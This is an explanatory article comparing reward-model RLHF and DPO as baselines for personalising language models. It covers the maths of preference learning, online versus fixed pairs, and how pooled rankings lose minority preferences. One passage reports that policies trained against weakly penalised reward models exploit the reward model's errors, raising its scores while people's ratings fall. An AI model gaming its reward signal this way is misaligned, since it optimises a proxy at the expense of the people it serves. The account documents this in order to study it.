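# Direct preference optimisation and reward-model RLHF as baselines for aligning language models to individual users

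## How reward-model RLHF turns people's choices into a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between alternative responses. In its standard form, engineers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, until its responses score highly. This form is called reward-model RLHF to distinguish it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method that trains on the same choices without a reward model. Both methods normally pool many people's choices and produce one model for everybody, so researchers who try to fit models to individual users use them as the baselines to improve on.

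A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, gave the right name and then ran on into scraps of web text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. Aligning a model to preferences means further training of this sort, which raises the probability of the responses people would choose.

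But people don't all choose alike. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other begins with sympathy and suggests a single calm run-through. Both contain decent advice, but a frightened user may well want the second, while someone who finds sympathy from software grating will want the first. Two readers who ask for a description of a storm at sea can also want different things without either being mistaken. One hopes for vivid images and the other for a plain account, perhaps because ornament gets in the way of the facts, or perhaps just as a matter of taste.

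A preference pair records one such choice as a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark on the response that a person preferred. The approach comes from robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a second or two each and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Good prose is also hard to define, though most readers can recognise it. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

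### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the pipeline that became standard for language models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers, whom OpenAI paid to write and judge responses, wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The training objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the training data are examples of a model answering requests. The resulting model replies in the right form and is the starting point for the later stages.

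Next, the model generates several responses to each prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Their comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. The labeller was usually not the person who had written the prompt and had to infer what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may have had different things in mind.

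### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, the method needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the two strengths. For two responses to the same prompt it takes this form:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

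Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The score r(x, y) can be any real number. The function exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

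Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Writing θ for its adjustable parameters, D for the collection of preference pairs, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises

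L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the pairs in D and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person actually made.

Suppose the reward model scores the vivid description of the storm at 1.2 and the plain one at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449) = 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the vivid version 69% of the time. If the labeller does so, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap a little, with an update proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the labeller picks the plain version, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap with an update proportional to 0.69.

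### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

With the reward model fixed, the language model itself goes back into training. At this stage it bears the name policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. A frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage serves as the reference model, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

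E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from a training set. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The engineers set β, which controls the strength of the penalty.

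For each response, the policy in effect receives r_θ(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. If a response scores 1.2, the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to produce it, and β is 0.05, then the penalty is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, which leaves 1.05. InstructGPT and its predecessor both optimised this quantity with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, raises the probability of those that did better than expected, and limits the size of each update. The policy receives the reward once, for the whole response.

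The reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty, a policy optimised hard enough will exploit its errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the output. The summaries improved at first, but then people's ratings diverged from the reward model's predictions, and under the weakest penalties its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues also intend it to stop the policy from collapsing into a single way of responding.

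### Where the user disappears

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the response y. Neither the reward nor the policy π(y | x) trained against it takes the person reading as an input.

Suppose a hundred people compare the two descriptions of the storm, and 69 choose the vivid one. In training, the pushes from the worked example cancel when the vivid version scores 0.8 higher, because 69 pushes of 0.31 towards it then balance 31 pushes of 0.69 towards the plain one. The same gap would fit a hundred people who all share the same mild preference for vivid prose and each pick it 69% of the time. In the first crowd, though, 31 people might want plain prose every time. The data no longer include names, so the two crowds can't be distinguished from this comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats the choices in both cases as noisy readings of one underlying score. Training then moves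 the policy towards the vivid version for everyone.

An individual user's preferences can still affect the reward model's score, but only through the prompt, x. For example, adding "plainly, please" to a request changes x and can change the score. This works only to the extent that users know what they like and remember to write it down, and that the training data contained requests of that kind.

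Reward-model RLHF was developed on tasks where it was natural to treat disagreement as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make mistakes at a constant rate. In the summarisation work, the researchers decided what made a good summary and hired labellers to apply that standard. They kept labellers who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the weakest performers. Taking the majority of three labels for the same pair of summaries raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is sound practice for judging a summary's accuracy, but in matters of taste a majority vote would discard the minority's preferences.

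Even with summaries, it is hard to tell whether labellers are unsure or have lasting differences in preference. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, labellers compared two summaries of a post about a bride-to-be who is anxious about shopping for a dress without a mother at her side. The first summary covers more of the post but misstates her worry, and the second is accurate but misses the main point. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. They may have been unsure, or they may have consistently differed in how much weight they gave accuracy and coverage, and a single vote from each can't settle which. Stiennon and colleagues chose this example to show the trade-off, so it doesn't indicate how common such splits are. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found it unclear how best to collect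 and use feedback on highly subjective preferences.

### The summarisation and InstructGPT experiments

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), using about 65,000 comparisons. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the RLHF models by about five points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it,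 the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, against 76% for human judges.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later repeated the experiment publicly and reports that its models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released model of 1.3 billion. GPT-3.5 judged the comparisons, and both models were larger than OpenAI's, so the result is better evidence that others can reproduce the method than that they improved it.

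InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might type. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Nearly half of the prompts in the comparison data asked for open-ended generation and another 11% for brainstorming, so a good part of this training already involved requests with no single right answer.

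For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to make these choices, after a screening test that included agreement with the researchers' own rankings. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). In the corresponding survey of the summarisation labellers, with 21 respondents, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

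Two labellers comparing the same pair of outputs agreed about 73% of the time in the InstructGPT project and 72% in the summarisation training data, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the choices of labellers they weren't trained on. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group.

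The small loss in moving to new labellers is evidence that the labellers had similar preferences. However, they also had the same employer, the same written instructions and a shared chat room where researchers settled doubtful cases, all of which push agreement up. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining quarter or so of judgements reflect mistakes or lasting differences of taste. Telling these apart would require repeated choices by the same identified people, but most comparisons in both projects had only one label. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average labeller may be undesirable where people disagree, and they suggested models that could take the preferences of particular groups as an input.

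### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

RLHF once dominated post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, but it is now one component among several. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes three broad kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. The last has grown fastest. It needs no reward model trained on human choices, but it only works on tasks a program can check, and a program cannot check whether a story is too florid. Preference fine-tuning is still used for qualities like that. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which is where two users are most likely to differ.

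Developers now tend to combine preference-trained reward models with other training signals. The training of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular, ended with a round of reinforcement learning that used both problems with checkable answers and reward models for general preferences. Engineers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, to score a batch of candidate responses and keep the best as examples for further supervised fine-tuning. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. The companies with the leading models do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much those methods rely on preference scores.

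Lambert's textbook describes a shift from human to synthetic data, including the use of AI models instead of human labellers to make judgements. This puts the training signal further from the eventual user. From late 2023, many builders of open models also dropped the separate reward model and adopted DPO, which is simpler. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has still continued to win out, for reasons he admits are hard to quantify.

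## How DPO trains on the same choices without a reward model

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In its original form it needs no reinforcement learning, so training resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset of pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the KL-penalised objective of reward-model RLHF.

### From a reward to a policy and back

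Take the reward r(x, y) as given. For each prompt x, the policy should then maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is positive, but its values across all responses don't add up to 1, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Their sum is

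Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by this sum gives a proper policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce the vivid and the plain description of the storm, which scored 1.2 and 0.4. With β = 1, the ideal policy produces the vivid one exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as often as the plain one. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the factor to exp(8), or about 3,000, so even this mild preference makes the policy choose the vivid one over the plain one almost every time.

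Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This leaves

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

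which gives the chance of a human choice in terms of two language models and no reward model. The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and fit it to the recorded choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])]

β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Anyone with both models can compute it for any text. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function has an equivalent of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they then predict the same choices and have the same ideal policy.

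The formula still contains no term for the person who made the choice.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) sets the strength of the push. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

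At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 2, both relative to the reference model. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 and −0.2, and the margin between them is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss falls to −log 0.574 = 0.554 and the weight to 1 − 0.574 = 0.426.

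The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown twentyfold (e³), yet the implied probability that a person prefers it is only 57%. The weight on this pair is still 85% of its starting value. With β = 1, the same shifts would give a margin of 3, a loss of 0.049 and a weight of 0.047, so training on this pair would be nearly over. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

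The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 4, the margin would again be 0.3, and the loss and the weight would be the same. This happens in practice, and Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, describe the drift of both responses' probabilities towards zero as a known pattern. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the logarithm, which changes faster as a probability gets smaller, so that lowering the rejected response's probability comes to dominate the update.

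The lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. Training on "vivid over plain" could leave the model less likely to write either storm description and more likely to write a third that no reader has judged. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss permits this because it also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some response outside the dataset scores at least as well, the ideal policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. Displacement isn't inevitable, however. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw no substantial fall in the chosen responses' probabilities when they trained on mathematics problems with freshly generated pairs.

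### When the two methods should agree

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods end at the same policy under ideal conditions. All choices must follow a single Bradley-Terry reward, the data must be unlimited, and the optimisation must be exact. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, and the policy must be able to represent π*.

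Real networks are limited, so the better method depends on whether the policy or the reward model is too weak. If the reward model is adequate but the policy can't represent π*, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may settle on a worse one. If only the reward model is inadequate, RLHF optimises the wrong score and DPO does better. If both are inadequate, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues saw this pattern in small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), in which they weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers.

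The policy also has a harder task than the reward model, which only has to give a finished response one score. The policy has to express the same preference through the probability of each token, which must reflect how well the texts that could follow that token would score. A preference that is simple as a score can be complicated in this form.

Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which only k out of d features affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, DPO needs about fourteen times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. The case is artificial, with responses only two tokens long and an idealised way of fitting the reward model. But in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward model also outperformed DPO's implicit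 reward as the number of pairs fell. One user will rarely supply even 1,000 pairs, so the difference may matter more when training on one user's choices than on choices pooled from many users.

Implicit rewards have a related weakness on unfamiliar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit reward models that can share the same data, loss and underlying language model. The implicit rewards generalised worse, mainly because they relied more on superficial token-level cues. For example, if a reader likes vivid prose, an implicit reward trained on their choices could end up favouring particular adjectives.

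### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

The two methods also train on different responses. DPO in its original form uses a fixed set of response pairs, often written by another model. Humans labelled these pairs, but the policy may no longer produce responses like them. RLHF trains on responses from the current policy, but scores them with a reward model, whose estimates become less reliable as the policy changes.

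How much a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons depends on the set's coverage, meaning how well it represents the responses that the ideal policy would give. If good responses are rare in the starting model's output, few of the comparisons will involve them. Online DPO deals with this by repeatedly drawing new pairs from the current policy and training on them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved that each round can improve coverage and so make the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, online DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to log(1/ε), whereas a learner limited to the starting model's samples needs, in the worst case, a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

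That proof assumes that the labels on the new pairs follow people's true preferences. Asking people to compare new pairs after every update would be slow and expensive, so online DPO usually uses a reward model to label them, which brings back the component that DPO had removed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that online DPO also takes more compute, because the model has to write several responses to every prompt and the reward model has to score them all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise that needs less compute, generating one batch from the current model before training and mixing it with existing pairs.

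The original experiments favoured DPO with fixed pairs. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. But in the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, which had only been pretrained. They used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO, so the dialogue comparison had no working PPO baseline.

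Later experiments with stronger models gave more mixed results. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real users' requests and labelled every pair with the same reward model, so the pairs differed only in how recently the responses had been generated. They measured length-corrected win rates on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The starting model scored 27.3%, DPO with fixed pairs 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%. Online DPO still scored 81.6% when the generating model was updated only every ten steps, so the pairs didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, scored 75.2%. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave lower figures but also put online DPO and GRPO far ahead of DPO with fixed pairs.

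In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found no such gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, which contains human comparisons of dialogue, and on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI models. They then used GPT-5.2 to compare each resulting model with the supervised starting model.

| Method | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 84.3% | 69.1% |
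| DPO, online | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| RLHF with PPO | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| RLHF with GRPO | 81.6% | 74.2% |

Neither family consistently performs better. Differences in labelling probably explain part of the disagreement with the Meta results. On HH-RLHF, switching to online training meant replacing human labels with a reward model's estimates, whereas at Meta the labels came from the same reward model either way. The starting model may matter too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that fresh pairs suit some models and existing pairs suit others, and proposes that the better choice depends on how far alignment has progressed.

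He and colleagues also found that as DPO moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting which of two held-out responses people had preferred, but the win rate of its own responses peaked and then fell. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a DPO-trained model's responses. The methods that used a reward model had the opposite problem. When they moved far enough from the reference model, their policies agreed with held-out human choices less than half the time, worse than chance.

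The paper's method, Ultra-DPO, trains on human preference pairs and fresh samples together, using the implicit reward to score the samples. It won 87.8% and 78.4% of comparisons on the two datasets, more than any alternative tested.

### Four baselines under one name

All these comparisons assume that everyone shares one set of preferences. When users' preferences differ, "the DPO baseline" or "the RLHF baseline" in a personalisation study can refer to any of four training set-ups, which give the model very different information about the user.

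| Baseline | What it trains on | What a win over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Everyone's pairs, with no sign of who chose | Information about the user helps |
| Pooled with a profile | Everyone's pairs, with a description or past texts of the user in the prompt | The method uses that information better than a prompt does |
| Separate | One user's pairs only | Learning from other users helps |
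| Own text | The user's own writing as the chosen response, a model's sample as the rejected one | The method makes better use of the user's writing, or of other data about the user |

Each row has a DPO and an RLHF version, trained on the same data.

If users' tastes differ, the pooled baseline is the easiest to beat, because it gives every user the same distribution of responses to the same prompt. Almost any usable information about the user should produce a gain, including a profile in the prompt. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of retrieving the most similar items from a user's history and placing them in the prompt. A DPO model with that prompt is already personalised, even if a results table lists it only as "DPO".

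Training separately for each user relies entirely on that user's data, so its performance depends on how much there is. Jin and colleagues note that small per-user modules are prone to overfitting when data are scarce. This baseline will therefore look weak in a study that gives each user ten pairs and strong in one that picks users with long histories.

The own-text set-up exists because many personal datasets contain no choices, only things the user wrote. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, used a user's real text as the chosen response. For the rejected one, they drew three samples from a model without the user's personal training and kept the one with the lowest implicit reward for that user. This yields pairs in the right format for DPO, but nobody has compared the two texts in each pair. The loss can fall because the model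 learns to tell human writing from machine writing, which has nothing to do with this user. What people write is also an imperfect guide to what they like to read, since someone who writes plain reports may still want vivid description in a story.

The advantage of Bu and colleagues' method, CoPE, fell by nearly half when the baseline also had the user's data. They scored outputs on five writing tasks by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with what the user actually wrote. On average, CoPE beat a model trained on other users' data by 10.6% and a model with a small adapter trained on the individual user's texts by 5.7%. The 100 test users were the ones with the longest histories, which favours any method that trains on each user separately. Both baselines used supervised fine-tuning, so neither figure measures CoPE's gain over pooled DPO or RLHF.

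Beating one baseline therefore doesn't show that a method would beat another. Suppose a new method's responses win 60% of comparisons with pooled DPO. If putting a short profile in the prompt would have won 65% against pooled DPO, the new method may well be worse than the profile, but a study that didn't test the profile wouldn't reveal this.

Tuning is another source of doubt. Bu and colleagues set β to 3.0 for one group of tasks and 0.05 for another, a sixtyfold difference, so a DPO baseline that copies its β from another paper may be far from its best. RLHF baselines can also vary from run to run. In He and colleagues' experiments, PPO's win rate on HH-RLHF had a standard deviation of three points across three random seeds, about as large as the gap between PPO and DPO. DPO baselines may also differ in whether they use fixed or fresh pairs, which made a 30-point difference in the Meta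 experiment.

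## What one shared ranking learns when users disagree

Reward-model RLHF and DPO both fit a single set of scores to all users' choices. If users have heterogeneous preferences, meaning they consistently prefer different responses to the same prompt, those scores describe a user who doesn't exist. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user".

### A reward that belongs to nobody

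Take a prompt with a plain answer and a vivid one. For 70% of users the plain answer is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30% the vivid answer is better by 3. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the user's own utilities as the scores. Users in the majority then pick the plain answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time, and users in the minority pick it σ(−3) = 4.7% of the time. In the pooled data, the plain answer wins

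0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

or 52.6% of comparisons. The reward gap that reproduces this figure is log(0.526/0.474) = 0.104 in favour of the plain answer.

No user has a gap anywhere near 0.104. The average of their gaps is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the vivid answer has the higher average utility. Collecting more pairs would only make the estimate of 0.104 more precise.

Training then magnifies this small gap. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability, the ideal policy writes the plain answer e^(0.104/0.1) = 2.8 times as often as the vivid one. All users get the plain answer about 74% of the time, even those who care a lot about vivid prose. If each group had its own policy, with the same β and reference model, the majority would get the plain answer more than 99.99% of the time, and the minority would get the vivid one even more often.

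### Borda count

With only two answers, the pooled reward favours whichever wins more comparisons. With more than two, it ranks them by Borda count, a long-established voting rule, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). In an election by Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate scores one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The version for preference pairs is a response's average win rate:

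BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a ≻ b)

Here n is the number of possible responses to the prompt, and p(a ≻ b) is the share of all users' choices between a and b that go to a. The sum includes a itself, with p(a ≻ a) = 1/2.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero. For the score of response a, this condition works out as

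Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a ≻ b)

The right-hand side is n times the Borda count of a. On the left, every response is compared with the same list of scores r(b). Since σ is increasing, a response with a higher score has a larger sum and therefore a higher Borda count, so ranking by score and ranking by Borda count give the same order.

If everyone has the same utilities, ranking responses by Borda count also ranks them by utility. When users disagree, the two rankings can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if users always choose the response they like better, each user's contribution to a response's Borda count is the response's percentile in that user's ranking of all the responses. The percentile is the same whether the user likes a response slightly more than all the others or far more.

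An imaginary assistant that helps school students apply to college illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices would make the assistant mention the grant less often, which is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

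Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that learns from anonymous comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data. This is because two populations can make identical choices and still differ in which response has the higher average utility.

### How the sampled responses change DPO's ranking

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO. With enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their normalised Borda count, which is the chance that a random user prefers a given response to a rival drawn from the responses in the dataset. Rivals that appear often in the dataset therefore count for more than rare ones.

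Their example has two equally large groups of users, A and B, and three responses:

| Response | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Users choose y₂ over y₁ 50.2% of the time. They choose y₁ over y₃ 57.5% of the time, but y₂ over y₃ only 52.0% of the time. Suppose y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and y₁ and y₂ share the rest equally. DPO then ranks y₂ above y₁. If y₃'s share rises to 4%, DPO ranks y₁ above y₂, although users' preferences have not changed. Two teams could therefore put the same question to the same users and still train DPO towards different answers, because they sampled the candidate responses from different models.

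This example is a near-tie, so it doesn't show how often sampling matters. Shirali and colleagues estimated that using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They inferred how much different groups valued each answer option and calculated the Borda rankings under different sampling rates. Moving away from equal sampling could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Survey options are a rough stand-in for a language model's responses.

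DPO can also favour a response that nobody feels strongly about. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, another third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, and DPO ranks it first, although it has the lowest average utility.

### How much utility a shared policy can lose

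Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion. They divide the best average utility any single policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users can end up with half the average utility that the best single policy would give them.

In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The number s says how reliably choices follow utility. At s = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

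(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

which is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.53 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The majority gets a tiny utility from every response except the special one. Gölz and colleagues balance the groups so that every comparison splits 50–50. The special response therefore can't be identified from the data, although its average utility exceeds that of the others by the factor above.

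More reliable choices make the bound worse because, in this model, a user's occasional inconsistency is the only sign of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always picks their favourite could like it a little more or a great deal more than the alternative.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or 6.4 at s = 5. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues show this with a case in which labellers mostly compare responses a and b with a popular third response, c, and rarely with each other. The scores of a and b then mainly reflect how each does against c. If the reference model almost never writes c, the limit forces the policy to choose between a and b using scores that are weak evidence of which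 is better.

This case arises only when the responses in the dataset differ greatly from those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the two match. But a mismatch isn't unusual, because DPO's fixed pairs often come from another model.

Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion equals the lower bound with or without the limit, so by this worst-case measure it is the best available way to train one policy for everyone.

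### Lost intensity, lost minorities and a missing input

Three separate things go wrong in the plain-or-vivid example, and they have different remedies.

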